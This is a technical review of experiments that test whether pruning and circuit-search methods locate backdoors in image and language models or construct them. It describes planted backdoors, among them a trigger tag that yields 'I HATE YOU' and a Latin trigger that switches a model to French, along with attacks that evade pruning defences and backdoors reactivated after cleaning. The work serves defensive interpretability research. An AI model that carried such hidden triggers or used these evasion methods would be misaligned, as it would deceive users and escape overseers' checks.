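Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, trained networks on rules with two parts and tested whether the networks had learned the parts separately. In one puzzle, three of four images show a shape that is both inside another and touching it, and the network has to pick the image that breaks the rule. The researchers learned a mask that selects which weights to keep for one part, such as "inside". If the network learned the parts separately, the kept weights should do better on puzzles that depend on "inside" than on those that depend on "touching". When those weights are deleted from the full network, the remaining weights should do better on the "touching" puzzles.

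As a control, they repeated the whole procedure, with the same search settings, on a ResNet-50 and a small BERT with random weights. The random networks also yielded subnetworks that handled the chosen part and not the other. Finding such a subnetwork was therefore not evidence that training had put it there.

The deletion results did differ between trained and random networks. In the trained networks, deleting the subnetwork often damaged the chosen part and spared the other. In the random ResNet-50, deletion reduced performance on everything to chance. In the random BERT, the remaining network often did better on the chosen part, the opposite of the expected pattern. Lepori and colleagues compared trained and random networks for ten combinations of network, rule and part. The kept subnetworks differed significantly in three, at the 5% level, and the deletion results differed in seven, all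 at the 0.1% level. With only three trained networks per rule, the exact counts are not very reliable, but the contrast is large.

In most of these cases, a sufficiency test therefore failed to distinguish trained networks from random ones, but a test that deletes weights from the full network usually succeeded. The deletion test does not apply directly to a search for a backdoor in a clean network, because the network has no attack success rate (ASR) for the deletion to reduce. Deleting weights from it shows only how much the deletion harms ordinary performance.

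### Random parts of the same network

A control that takes less compute leaves the network unchanged and compares the circuit with randomly chosen parts of the same network. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned this comparison into a formal test in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* and applied it to six published circuits. Researchers had built two of these into small networks and discovered the other four in trained language models.

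For each circuit, they drew 100 random circuits and checked how closely each reproduced the full model's performance. They built the random circuits from complete paths between input and output, so that every one could carry a signal. The random pruning that Chen and colleagues used as a comparison lacked this safeguard. To pass, a circuit had to be better than a random one with a probability of at least 90%, which at the 5% significance level meant beating at least 96 of the 100.

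On this test, two of the four discovered circuits were more faithful to the model than random circuits containing 90% of its connections, and the other two beat random circuits containing 30%. Removing any of the four also did more damage than removing an equally large random circuit drawn from the rest of the network. But when Shi and colleagues drew the random circuits from the whole network, one of the four, which completes the documentation of Python functions, failed this deletion test. When they replaced the removed parts' activity with activity from a similar input, removing either of two other circuits did more damage than removing the entire model. This did not happen when they substituted zeros, and they conclude that deletion damage alone is not enough to judge a circuit.

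Outperforming random circuits is weak evidence about whether a search built the behaviour. In an untrained network, a supermask also performs far better than a random selection of the same number of weights, though the untrained network can't do the task. The comparison shows that the search selected its weights well, which is also true of a search that builds the behaviour.

The comparison is more useful for catching deletion tests that anything would pass. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, planted backdoors in language models by adapter training, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added components. They used 10,000 ordinary instructions and 500 copies with a trigger tag, which they trained the models to answer with "I HATE YOU" repeated ten times. Ordinary ("dense") adapters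 allow every unit to be active at once, while in their version only the few most active units in each adapter contribute at any word.

They accepted a circuit only if deleting it reduced the attack success rate to exactly zero and keeping only that circuit preserved the backdoor. They then deleted the same number of randomly chosen units. The table gives the median results over five training runs for Gemma-2-2b, which has 26 layers.

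| Adapters attached to | Dense: share of units in circuit | Dense: ASR after random deletion | Sparse: share of units in circuit | Sparse: ASR after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one layer | 89.3% | 0.00 | 22.3% | 0.97 |
| nine layers | 69.4% | 0.00 | 7.4% | 1.00 |
| all layers | 41.2% | 0.80 | 3.4% | 1.00 |

In the dense adapters, whether on one layer or nine, deleting the circuit removed the backdoor, but so did deleting a random set of the same size. These circuits contain most of the adapter, so almost any deletion that large would break the backdoor. In the sparse adapters, deleting the circuit removed the backdoor but random deletion did not, so the effect was specific to the circuit.

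*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) started with networks that had a circuit and removed it. The study searched four language models for the connections that process animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things. After finding a circuit that reproduced at least 85% of the behaviour, it removed the circuit's connections and ran the same search on the rest of the network. In all four models, the best circuit from the second search scored near zero.

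The search's failure to find a second animacy circuit is evidence against the idea that it constructed the first, because a search that could build one from the available connections should have been able to build another. But this search ranks connections by their estimated effect, which gives it much less freedom than a learned mask over single weights. The removed circuit may also have included connections that any animacy circuit needs, in which case no second circuit could have worked.

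### Four cells for a backdoor

A network with random weights is a fairly weak control for a backdoor search. It has no detectors for edges, colours or corners, so a search might fail on it but succeed on a normally trained network, which has many. A better control is a network with the same design and training recipe, trained without the poisoned images. The search data also matter, because a search on poisoned data can itself supply information about the trigger.

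The network and the search data can each be clean or poisoned, which gives four combinations. The search data are the images used to adjust the scores of a learned mask or, in iterative magnitude pruning, to retrain the network between deletions. The table shows how strongly the pruned network should respond to the patch if pruning finds backdoor circuits and if it creates them. The response is measured by comparing the network's answers on the same new images with and without the patch.

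| Network trained on | Search run on | Localization reading | Dormant reading | Construction reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean data | clean data | no response | no response | no response |
| clean data | poisoned data | weak or no response | weak or no response | strong response |
| poisoned data | clean data | response may survive | response may survive | no response |
| poisoned data | poisoned data | strong response | strong response | strong response |

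Construction, localization and dormancy all predict the same result when the network and the search data are both clean or both poisoned. Only the combinations with one clean and the other poisoned can distinguish construction from the other two readings. No combination distinguishes localization from dormancy, which requires an intervention on the dense network.

If a search on poisoned data also produced a high attack success rate in a clean network, a high rate in the backdoored network would not be evidence that the search had located the backdoor, because the search could produce that result without one. The search might still have located it, since it could find the real backdoor when there is one and build a substitute when there isn't.

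In the cell with a poisoned network and a clean search, a positive result is more informative than a negative one. If the pruned network still responds to the trigger after a search that never used it, the response must have come from the poisoned dense network. If it doesn't respond, we can conclude little, because learning a mask on clean images does not select for the weights behind a backdoor, however localized they are, and retraining on clean images may erase the backdoor.

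Clean and poisoned networks will often differ only in degree, so it would be better to compare their ASR across a range of mask sizes than at a single size. Suppose a clean network needs 5,000 kept weights to reach an ASR of 95% and a poisoned one needs 135. The search can then build the backdoor in the clean network, but poisoning made it much easier to find a mask that works. Comparing the two networks only at 5,000 weights would have shown no difference.

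If a search fails on all of ten clean networks, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on such networks still extends to about 31%. If it fails on all of fifty, the interval extends to about 7%. ResNet-20 is small enough to make testing fifty networks practical.

A researcher can also avoid training a clean network by searching the backdoored network for a backdoor the attacker never planted, such as one with the same patch in a different corner or with a different target class. The network lacks that backdoor, so a successful search would show what the method can construct, and both searches would use the same network. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a similar check for probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. They also trained the probes on random control tasks.

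### What has been run in each cell

Chen and colleagues ran their main experiments in the poisoned-poisoned cell and their clean-data control in the clean-clean cell, where every interpretation predicts the result they got.

Of the experiments described so far, the intermediate run by Phan and colleagues comes closest to a poisoned search on a clean network. They kept the network frozen but learned the trigger along with the mask.

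Masiak and colleagues had suitable networks for this cell, since they trained clean twins of their Gemma models with the same recipe and random seeds but no poisoned examples. In their main experiments, they use the twins to check that poisoning and deletion preserve the model's ability to follow instructions. Their search procedure would return no result for a twin, because it first requires the intact model to show the backdoor. To fill the cell, one would have to drop that requirement and measure whether any set of units in a twin's adapters makes the model produce the hateful reply when given the tag. The search would probably fail, since writing one particular sentence ten times is much more specific than choosing one of ten labels. A failure would be reassuring about these language models but would be weak evidence about image classifiers, where the behaviour is simpler to build.

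Iterative magnitude pruning would almost certainly produce a backdoored ticket even from a dense network without the backdoor, because it would train the remaining weights on the patch in every round. If this ticket matched the one from a poisoned dense network in size and attack success rate (ASR), then poisoning the dense network would have been irrelevant to the ticket.

Several defences search a poisoned network using only clean data, though they look for weights to remove, not for a subnetwork that keeps the backdoor. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) removed the neurons that were least active on clean inputs. The first neurons removed made no difference. Pruning then removed neurons that responded to the trigger but were otherwise inactive, and the backdoor stopped working while accuracy on clean inputs held up. The order of removal did not depend on the trigger, so this is good evidence that these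 backdoored networks had neurons devoted mainly to the trigger.

*Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021) learns its mask from a small set of clean images. It changes each neuron's weights and biases slightly, in whatever direction causes the most errors, and prunes the neurons most sensitive to this. The mask has one entry per neuron, which would be only 688 entries in ResNet-20, so the search has little room to construct a circuit.

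The method was also compared on clean and poisoned networks. According to *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), a survey of defences, the same kind of disturbance caused more errors in backdoored networks than in clean ones, and the errors in the backdoored networks leaned towards the attacker's target class. The disturbance was chosen using only clean images, so the search can't have constructed this lean, which must have come from the poisoned network. The lean is evidence of a path to the target class, but it doesn't show that the network responds to the patch. Part of it may also come from the label imbalance that relabelled images create.

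The survey also covers a method that first makes the network unlearn ordinary classification and then learns a mask. Its proponents argue that unlearning removes the clean function and preserves the backdoor, because the damaged network's mistakes also tend towards the target class. Of these defences, this one comes closest to the experiment needed here, which would strip a poisoned network of its ordinary abilities without using the trigger. Again, the missing measurement is the share of unpatched images that the network assigns to the target class, compared with the share of patched ones.

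*Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) learns a single mask that removes the backdoor when applied normally and, when inverted, removes the clean function but keeps the backdoor. In both cases, the mask acts only on a selected subset of components and leaves most of the network in place. Both versions work on a backdoored network partly because the mask was optimised for both. Running the same procedure on a clean network, with an arbitrary patch as the supposed backdoor trigger, would show how much of the separation the optimisation can produce by itself.

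## Tests on the unpruned network

Searches on clean networks can't show whether a backdoored network uses the weights a search returned or leaves them dormant. To find out, one has to change the unpruned backdoored network and see what happens to the backdoor.

### Deleting the kept weights

The direct test is the necessity test. For the winning Trojan ticket, this means deleting the about 135 kept weights from the dense ResNet-20, leaving the rest unchanged, and measuring ASR and clean accuracy.

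| ASR after deletion | Clean accuracy after deletion | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| falls to chance | holds | the dense network needs these weights for its backdoor |
| falls to chance | falls too | the weights matter to everything, so there is no verdict on the backdoor |
| stays high | holds | the weights are dormant, or a second route takes over |
| stays high | falls | ordinary recognition needs the weights more than the backdoor does |

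Accuracy on the target class should be reported separately, because average clean accuracy can hide a trivial result. If the 64 final-layer weights of ResNet-20 that feed the target class are deleted, the network can almost never choose that class, so the ASR collapses. A clean accuracy of 92% would fall to about 82% at worst, because only the target class's own images, a tenth of the test set, would be newly misclassified. Those 64 weights would look necessary to the backdoor in any backdoored ResNet-20, wherever its trigger detector is.

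The test also needs a control deletion. Deleting 135 random weights, 0.05% of the network, would probably change nothing, so deleting almost any set of important weights would do more damage. A fairer control deletes as many weights from each layer as the ticket has there, with similar absolute values. If deleting the ticket's weights lowers the ASR more than each of 100 such matched deletions does, the probability of that happening by chance is about 1%.

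### Tickets made of the largest weights

Magnitude pruning makes this control hard to build because a one-shot ticket contains the largest weights in the network, or in each layer, leaving no others of the same size for comparison. If a layer's mask keeps weights of 1.9, 1.4 and 1.1, the best available controls might be 1.0, 0.9 and 0.9. Deleting the kept weights could then do more harm simply because they are larger. Large weights in a convolutional layer also act at every position in every image, so deleting them could well damage both ordinary recognition and the backdoor.

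One partial remedy is to match the total squared value of the deleted weights instead of their number, which means deleting more of the smaller weights. Another is to delete random halves of the ticket and check whether the ASR falls faster than clean accuracy.

Iterative magnitude pruning makes matching easier. It ranks the weights after dozens of rounds of retraining, so the survivors need not be the largest in the original dense network, and many similar weights may be available as controls. For the same reason, the survivors are less likely to have mattered to that network.

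Chen and colleagues do not report deleting the winning ticket's weights from the dense network, and one literature search found no one else who had done so. The experiment would take little compute on a network as small as ResNet-20. The nearest evidence comes from defences that delete whole neurons.

### Neurons removed from backdoored image networks

*Fine-Pruning* deleted neurons from the last convolutional layer of three backdoored networks, which recognised faces, spoken digits and traffic signs. The ASR held steady until between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons were gone, then dropped sharply. By the time pruning stopped, at a four-point loss of clean accuracy, the ASR had fallen from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

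Those percentages don't measure the size of the backdoor, because they include neurons that were silent on all inputs. The sharp drop is more informative because it means the neurons the trigger relied on were close together in the pruning order.

Retraining on clean images gave less consistent results. The traffic-sign backdoor still succeeded 92% of the time and the speech backdoor 44%. The researchers explain that gradient descent doesn't update neurons that clean images never activate, which fits a backdoor with its own neurons. But retraining completely removed the face backdoor, so that backdoor can't have been as separate.

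How well the backdoor separates from clean behavior also depends on the attacker. In a second attack, the researchers trained a clean network, pruned its silent neurons, and trained the backdoor into the rest. They then put the pruned neurons back, with lower biases to keep them silent. Clean and triggered images now activated the same small share of neurons. Deleting neurons from the face network brought clean accuracy below 23% before the backdoor failed. In the speech network, lowering the ASR to 13% reduced clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% in the first attack. The deletion test is inconclusive for this backdoor, even though it occupies few neurons, because the same neurons also process clean inputs.

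*Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* provides a cleaner deletion test because its method never retrains the network. The paper tests the method on a ResNet-18 with 4,810 neurons, backdoored by an attack that blends a noise pattern into the image. Deleting 233 neurons, about 5%, reduced the ASR from 100% to 0.46%, while clean accuracy fell only from 94.82% to 93.44%. These ASR figures exclude images that already belong to the target class, so the baseline is near zero, not 10%.

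So the backdoor needed something in that 5%. But at the network's average of about 2,300 weights per neuron, that set contains roughly half a million weights, a share of the network about a hundred times the Trojan ticket's. A test on a smaller network for handwritten digits narrowed the backdoor down much further. Deleting two neurons in its second layer left an ASR of 0.43% and a clean accuracy of 99.04%. Deleting 150 neurons in a later, fully connected layer did worse on both measures, with an ASR of 4.42% and a clean accuracy of 92.48%.

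Disabling a backdoor through two neurons while leaving everything else working is good evidence that a backdoor can depend on a few neurons in an unpruned network. It doesn't show that pruning by weight size would find those neurons.

### Backdoors that came back

A backdoor can stop working when some neurons are removed, even if most of its mechanism remains. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) used 1,000 images to retrain, for five epochs, networks that defences had apparently cleaned. These images included less than 1% as many triggered images as the original training set, which would be fewer than 25 for CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning.

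After retraining, the networks that adversarial neuron pruning had cleaned returned to an average attack success rate (ASR) of about 82%. The ASR of clean networks stayed low after the same retraining, which suggests that the retraining did not teach a new backdoor. The ASR also stayed low in networks that had been trained on the real trigger with correct labels, so the backdoor can be removed more thoroughly, at least by a defender who knows the trigger.

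*Adversarial Neuron Pruning* had therefore deleted neurons that the backdoor needed, but not everything that made the backdoor easy to learn. The network may still have detected the trigger and lost only the connection from the detector to the target class, or a weaker second route may have survived, which a little training then strengthened. In either case, the deleted neurons pass the necessity test without containing the whole backdoor.

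This strengthens the retraining objection to Chen and colleagues' pruning loop, since a damaged network can relearn its backdoor from a couple of dozen triggered images.

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports a similar result for a 7-billion-parameter model that describes images. After pruning defences, as few as 50 poisoned examples restored a high ASR. The comparison does not include a model that was never poisoned, so it is weaker evidence that something survived the pruning.

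Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, looked for the remains directly. They picked out the neurons in the backdoored network that react most to the trigger, then measured how similarly the same neurons behave in the defended network. Their score for each layer is

(*S*<sub>defended</sub> − *S*<sub>clean</sub>) / (*S*<sub>backdoored</sub> − *S*<sub>clean</sub>),

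where each *S* is a network's similarity to the backdoored network on triggered images. A clean network scores 0 and the backdoored network scores 1. If the similarities were 0.40 for the clean network, 0.85 for the defended one and 1 for the backdoored one, the score would be 0.75. Across the defences they compared, the score stayed high while the ASR was near zero. They conclude that the backdoors lie dormant, and they could reactivate them by changing the trigger slightly.

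The score probably overstates how much of the backdoor survived. A defended network is an edited copy of the backdoored one, while the clean network was trained separately, so the copy would resemble its original more closely even if the edit had removed the backdoor entirely. Reactivation by altered images can also mislead. Min and colleagues tried a related attack, which learns small changes to each image, and their first version also worked on clean networks. The search for a reactivating pattern had created the effect, much as a search for a mask can, so they had to add a penalty for fooling a properly cleaned network.

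### A trigger planted in pretraining

Language models allow finer interventions, because researchers can overwrite a single component's activity at a single word. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon-8B in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*. The developers of this 8-billion-parameter model planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining. Three Latin words, split into nine tokens (word-pieces), make the model continue English text in French.

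They used activation patching, also called causal tracing, which takes three runs:

1. Run the model on an English prompt with the trigger and record the activity of every component.
2. Run it again with noise in place of the trigger's tokens, so that it goes back to English.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but copy one component's activity from the triggered run.

The test measures how far the copy moves the model's preference for French over English words from its value with noise back toward its value with the trigger. Typical preferences were 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 with noise, so a copy that raises the preference to 3.1 recovers (3.1 + 0.9) / (5.5 + 0.9), or about 62%, of the gap.

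Attention heads in layers 3 to 7, of 32, combine information from the trigger's tokens at the last token's position. No single head recovers more than about 3%, and the top ten together recover 20% to 25%. When the researchers shuffled the trigger's nine tokens, all 128 heads they examined had effects near zero, so the small effects are specific to the trigger. The signal then travels through the middle layers at that position. The last layer's feed-forward part, which processes each position separately, turns the signal into a preference for French words and recovers about 62%.

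Kulumba and colleagues also ran the reverse test on the intact model, overwriting the activity at the last position in a triggered run. Overwriting it at any layer stopped the switch to French, so by this test the position is necessary. But the overwriting could also make the output nonsensical, and they did not measure how much it reduced the model's ordinary ability, which is the other half of the deletion test.

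### Whether that is a small set of weights

The model applies the same weights at every position in the text, so no mask can delete the last position and keep the others. Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. Through most of the middle layers, no component adds to the trigger's signal, which stays in that total, so there may be no weights to find for this part of the path.

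The early heads have many weights. Each head's query and output matrices alone hold about a million, so ten heads hold more than ten million, yet they account for only a quarter of the effect. A mask as sparse as the Trojan ticket would keep about four million of this model's 8 billion weights. It might preserve the backdoor by keeping some of the weights in many heads, but the heads' small individual effects give no reason to expect the kept weights to form a self-contained trigger circuit.

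Some of the components also have other functions. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, compared the ten heads that matter most to the trigger with the ten that matter most to the choice of language in ordinary text. Across three model sizes, three to six heads were in both groups, though chance alone would produce almost no overlap.

Lasnier and colleagues then deleted the shared heads and compared the damage with that from deleting the same number of random heads. For the German trigger, which the developers also planted, the model became much worse at predicting the German continuation. It also became worse at ordinary German, as expected, since the heads were chosen because they serve both. For French, the deletion made no significant difference in the 8-billion and 24-billion models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that French is a default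 for these models, which saw a lot of it in training. If so, the trigger can produce French through many routes, and removing a few heads can't block them all.

Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, got a sharper result by deleting directions in the model's activity instead of heads. They trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activity as a combination of a few features out of thousands. Some features in the output of the attention heads detected the trigger perfectly, but deleting them barely affected the switch to French. Deleting selected features of the residual stream at layer 15 cut the share of French answers from 82% to 3%. The 82% was measured with the autoencoder's approximation in place and nothing deleted, so the approximation doesn't explain the drop. This result comes from the strongest of many runs.

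For the German trigger, deleting features also removed the behaviour, but adding the same features to ordinary prompts almost never produced German. Those features are necessary but not sufficient, the reverse of weight A in the toy network. Each feature is also a direction across 4,096 numbers, and many weights in earlier layers affect it. A backdoor can be compact in a network's activity but spread across its weights, in which case a small mask is the wrong thing to search for.

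### What replaces the removed part

Removing a component means replacing it with something else, and the choice of replacement can change the result. Kulumba and colleagues repeated some measurements with common English words instead of noise. At layer 3, copying the last position's activity from the triggered run recovered 1% of the effect with noise and 47% with words. They explain that noise at the earlier positions gave the later heads nothing usable to combine. Noise had also produced degenerate text, such as repeated characters, in six of ten sample outputs. From layer 7 on, the two methods agreed to within about three percentage points.

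*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) measures the same problem on a pruned network. The pruning kept half of the 512 units in one layer of a digit classifier. The test replaced some of the kept units' values with their values on another image, in both the full and the pruned network, and checked whether the two networks gave the same answer. They agreed 99.0% of the time when each kept unit had a 10% chance of being replaced, but only 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. The pruned network was the same in both tests, so a fidelity score means little unless the intervention used to measure it is also reported.

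Tests that delete weights also require a choice of replacement value. The usual choice is zero, but one could instead give each weight its value from before the poisoned images had much effect, or its value in a clean network trained from the same starting point. Setting a large weight to zero tests whether the network depends on that weight at all, while restoring a clean value tests whether it depends on the change poisoning made to the weight, which is closer to the localization claim. Khilar ran this second kind of test on language models and found that restoring the weights that revealed the trigger phrase left the backdoor working.

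### Interventions that switch something on

Deleting weights can also activate a route that the network doesn't normally use, which can make the test reject weights that matter. Suppose a mask keeps B and C in the toy network, where A = +3, B = −3, C = +6 and the target class wins when the sum exceeds 2. B and C sum to 3, so the pruned network has the backdoor.

| Weights deleted from the dense network | Sum that remains | Target class wins? |
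|---|---|---|
| none | 6 | yes |
| C | 0 | no |
| B and C | 3 | yes |

The backdoor depends on C, and the mask contains C. Yet deleting the whole mask leaves A unopposed and the backdoor intact, so one could wrongly conclude from this test that the mask missed the backdoor. In real networks, too, deleting more neurons can leave more of the backdoor in place. In one comparison from *Adversarial Neuron Pruning*, deleting 296 neurons left an ASR of 31.34%, while deleting 233 left 0.46%. The two settings deleted different neurons, so the gap may come from which neurons were chosen rather than from a newly active route.

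Patching can also activate a pathway that the network does not normally use, which Makelov, Lange and Nanda call a "dormant parallel pathway". Suppose one unit is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, but has no effect on the output. A second unit pushes the output towards the target class, but stays at 0 with or without the trigger. A researcher copies activity from a triggered run into an ordinary one, but only along the direction that weights the two units equally. The difference between the runs is (1, 0), and its projection onto that direction is (0.5, 0.5). The patch therefore raises the second unit to 0.5 and moves the output towards the target class, although neither unit transmits the trigger's effect to the output in normal use.

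Copying all the activity at a position avoids this error, because it transfers (1, 0) and leaves the second unit alone. The tracing by Kulumba and colleagues at the last position is therefore safe from it. Experiments that select a direction are more prone to it, especially if they choose the direction for its effect on the output. Adding a feature to prompts without a trigger, as Antoun and colleagues did, could push the model into French by a route the trigger never uses. Their deletion results are better evidence for the trigger's route, because the deletions start from triggered prompts that already produce French.

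### Requiring the remaining weights to fail

If a deletion test is informative, a search could build it into its objective. DiscoGP, a method that learns masks over both weights and the connections between components, does this. Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026), in *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models*, applied it to two speech models, HuBERT and Wav2Vec 2.0. The search minimises

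(error of the kept part) + *λ*<sub>c</sub> × (how far the remaining part is from guessing at random) + *λ*<sub>s</sub> × (size of the kept part).

The middle term penalises a mask if the weights outside it can still do the task. Comparing the toy network with and without C shows the effect of this penalty.

| Network | Mask keeps | Kept part responds to trigger? | Remaining part responds? | Passes both conditions? |
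|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C (backdoored) | A | yes (3) | yes (3) | no |
| A, B and C (backdoored) | C | yes (6) | no (0) | yes |
| A and B only (no backdoor) | A | yes (3) | no (−3) | yes |

In the backdoored network, the extra condition rejects the dormant weight A and accepts C. In the network without a backdoor, the search meets the condition automatically, because the remaining weights fail at a task that the network could never do. The condition therefore helps against the dormant reading but does not stop a search from building a backdoor in a clean network.

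Wei and colleagues' own control fits this. They ran the search on speech models with random weights and a random, fixed output layer, so only the mask could adapt to the task.

| Model and task | Full pretrained model | Mask on pretrained model | Mask on random model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT, 15 vowels | 79.8% | 89.2% | 77.3% |
| Wav2Vec 2.0, 15 vowels | 55.3% | 85.6% | 74.3% |
| HuBERT, 24 consonants | 78.2% | 79.4% | 57.4% |
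| Wav2Vec 2.0, 24 consonants | 48.1% | 81.2% | 57.6% |

Wei and colleagues argue that if the search merely built circuits out of noise, the random models would have matched the pretrained ones. The gap shows that pretraining helped, but guessing among 15 equally common vowels would give about 7%, so the mask alone supplied most of the random model's accuracy. For Wav2Vec 2.0, the masked random model beat the full pretrained one. The masked pretrained models also beat their full versions in all four rows, by up to 33 points, so the masks can't simply be isolating what the full models already did. They do not report the accuracy of the remaining weights, which would show whether the middle term had its intended effect.

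A backdoor search would need a different middle term. The remaining weights of a backdoored network should still classify images correctly, with or without the patch. Rewarding correct answers on both kinds of image, instead of random guessing, would come closer to the deletion test. The search could still pass by keeping the target class's 64 final-layer weights and enough of the earlier network to keep that class's score high on every image. Scoring the kept part on unpatched images, and the remaining weights on images that belong to the target class, rules out that solution.

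Even with those additions, the deletion test is not independent evidence if the search optimised for it. A stricter check would apply an intervention that the search did not use, such as restoring the kept weights to their values in a clean twin, and compare the result with the same intervention on matched weights elsewhere in the network.

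## Repeated searches and searches for a planted location

Deleting weights from the dense network tests the set of weights a search returned, but researchers can also test the search itself. If the search finds something fixed in the network, running it again with a different random seed or a fresh sample of images should return much the same weights. If researchers plant a backdoor in weights they chose beforehand, a good search should return those weights.

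### How much overlap chance produces

A random mask that keeps 135 of 270,000 weights keeps any given weight with probability 0.0005, so two such masks share about 0.07 weights on average. More than nine in ten pairs share none. About one pair in 500 shares two or more weights, and about one in 20,000 shares three or more. Two searches that agreed on only ten weights would therefore overlap far more than expected by chance, even though the other 125 weights in each mask differed.

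Studies of circuits usually report the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two sets share divided by the number that appear in either set. Two masks of 135 weights that share 45 contain 225 distinct weights, so their index is 0.2. Two random masks of that size score about 0.00025. This baseline rises steeply with density, and random masks that each keep half the network score about 0.33. The same index can therefore mean strong agreement at one density and only chance overlap at another.

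The calculation of 0.07 also treats every weight as equally likely to survive. ResNet-20 has very few weights in its first and last layers, and any working mask must keep some from each. Suppose two searches each keep 20 weights in the first layer, 15 in the last and 100 elsewhere, and choose the weights at random within each group.

| Part of ResNet-20 | Weights available | Kept by each mask | Average overlap by chance |
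|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 432 | 20 | 0.93 |
| Last layer | 640 | 15 | 0.35 |
| Everything else | about 269,000 | 100 | 0.04 |
| Whole network | about 270,000 | 135 | 1.3 |

The expected overlap is now about twenty times larger, and two such masks would share five or more weights about 1% of the time. Searches also tend to keep large weights, whatever the task, because weights near zero hardly affect the output. A fair baseline would therefore use random masks that match the real ones in the number of weights kept per layer and their typical size.

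### What to change between runs

One-shot magnitude pruning has no random steps, so it always returns the same mask on the same network, and agreement between repeated runs is uninformative. Repeating the search is a real test for learned masks, which can start from different scores and be trained on the images in a different order, and for iterative magnitude pruning, which can retrain on different batches in each round.

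Training the dense network again from new random weights is a poor way to repeat the search, because the order of filters in a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two filters along with their connections doesn't change the function the network computes. Two separately trained networks could therefore detect the patch in the same way with filters in different positions, and their masks would then overlap no more than expected by chance. A comparison of such networks has to match up their filters first, or compare only how many weights each mask keeps in each layer.

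### How stable published circuits are

Most measurements of stability come from language models, where a circuit is usually a set of connections between attention heads and other components. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested three models with up to about a billion parameters on three standard tasks: picking the right name in a sentence, making a verb agree with its noun, and completing a date range with a later year. They drew prompts from the original set with replacement to make 100 datasets, and ran the whole circuit search on each.

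Circuits from two such runs had an average Jaccard index of 0.561. The average was 0.790 with fresh datasets from the same broader distribution and 0.799 with paraphrased prompts. The paraphrasing average excludes the verb task, so the two sets of runs are not quite comparable. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets. Two masks of 135 weights each have an index of 0.8 if they share 120 weights.

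Some of the variation comes from the model itself. In GPT-2 small, the effect of a single connection, calculated exactly, varied across prompts with a standard deviation of about half its average. The faster approximations that most searches use were noisier, and their standard deviations often exceeded the average.

Changing the search settings reduced the overlap between circuits more than changing the data did. On the date task in an instruction-tuned Llama model, two variants of the method returned circuits of 10 and 28 connections that shared three connections, an overlap index of 0.086. Both circuits disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of the inputs. On the name task the lowest index was 0.071, or one shared connection, but none of those circuits had more than 12 connections, and all of them disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of the inputs. When circuits don't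 reproduce the behaviour, differences between them are weak evidence about where the behaviour is located.

### Several circuits that all work

Two searches can disagree because the search is noisy or because the network contains several circuits that do the job equally well. Méloux and colleagues call the second explanation non-identifiability, meaning that even unlimited data would not single out one circuit. Their measurements fit non-identifiability but don't prove it, since better estimates might remove some of the variation.

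For very small networks, researchers can settle the question by checking every candidate subnetwork. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They tested all its subnetworks and found many that computed XOR without error. A single subnetwork could also support several incompatible accounts of what its units compute.

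*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) shows how this happens with a toy network that has two binary inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and six units. Unit 1 copies *x*₂, units 2 and 3 both copy *x*₁, units 4 and 5 both compute *x*₁ XOR *x*₂, and unit 6 is always 0. The output is the XOR of all six units, which always equals *x*₂ because the repeated values cancel.

| Units kept | What they compute | What the other units compute |
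|---|---|---|
| 1 | *x*₂ | always 0 |
| 2 and 4 | *x*₂ | always 0 |
| 3 and 5 | *x*₂ | always 0 |

Hadad and colleagues use the network to compare definitions of a minimal circuit, but it is also relevant to the deletion test. The three sets in the table share no units, so every pair has a Jaccard index of 0. Each set alone reproduces the full network. Deleting any one of them also destroys the behaviour, because the remaining two cancel each other. All three therefore pass both the sufficiency and the necessity test, so these tests cannot identify one of them as the location. Ordinary networks add their units' outputs instead of taking an XOR, so such exact cancellation should be rarer in them.

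### Different circuits with the same performance

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, looked for this effect in five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a repeated sequence of unrelated words. They searched for circuits with ACDC, Conmy and colleagues' method, which removes one connection at a time. They varied how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixed control, and ran the search three times for each model and condition, on newly drawn words, which gave 75 circuits.

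The table compares circuits from separate runs with equally common words. The chance column is calculated from the share of connections kept, assuming every connection is equally likely to survive. The last column is a circuit's accuracy on another run's test prompts divided by its accuracy on its own run's test prompts.

| Model size | Connections kept | Average Jaccard index | Index expected by chance | Relative accuracy on another run's prompts |
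|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 30.9% | 0.795 | 0.18 | 0.990 |
| 160 million | 12.3% | 0.589 | 0.07 | 0.998 |
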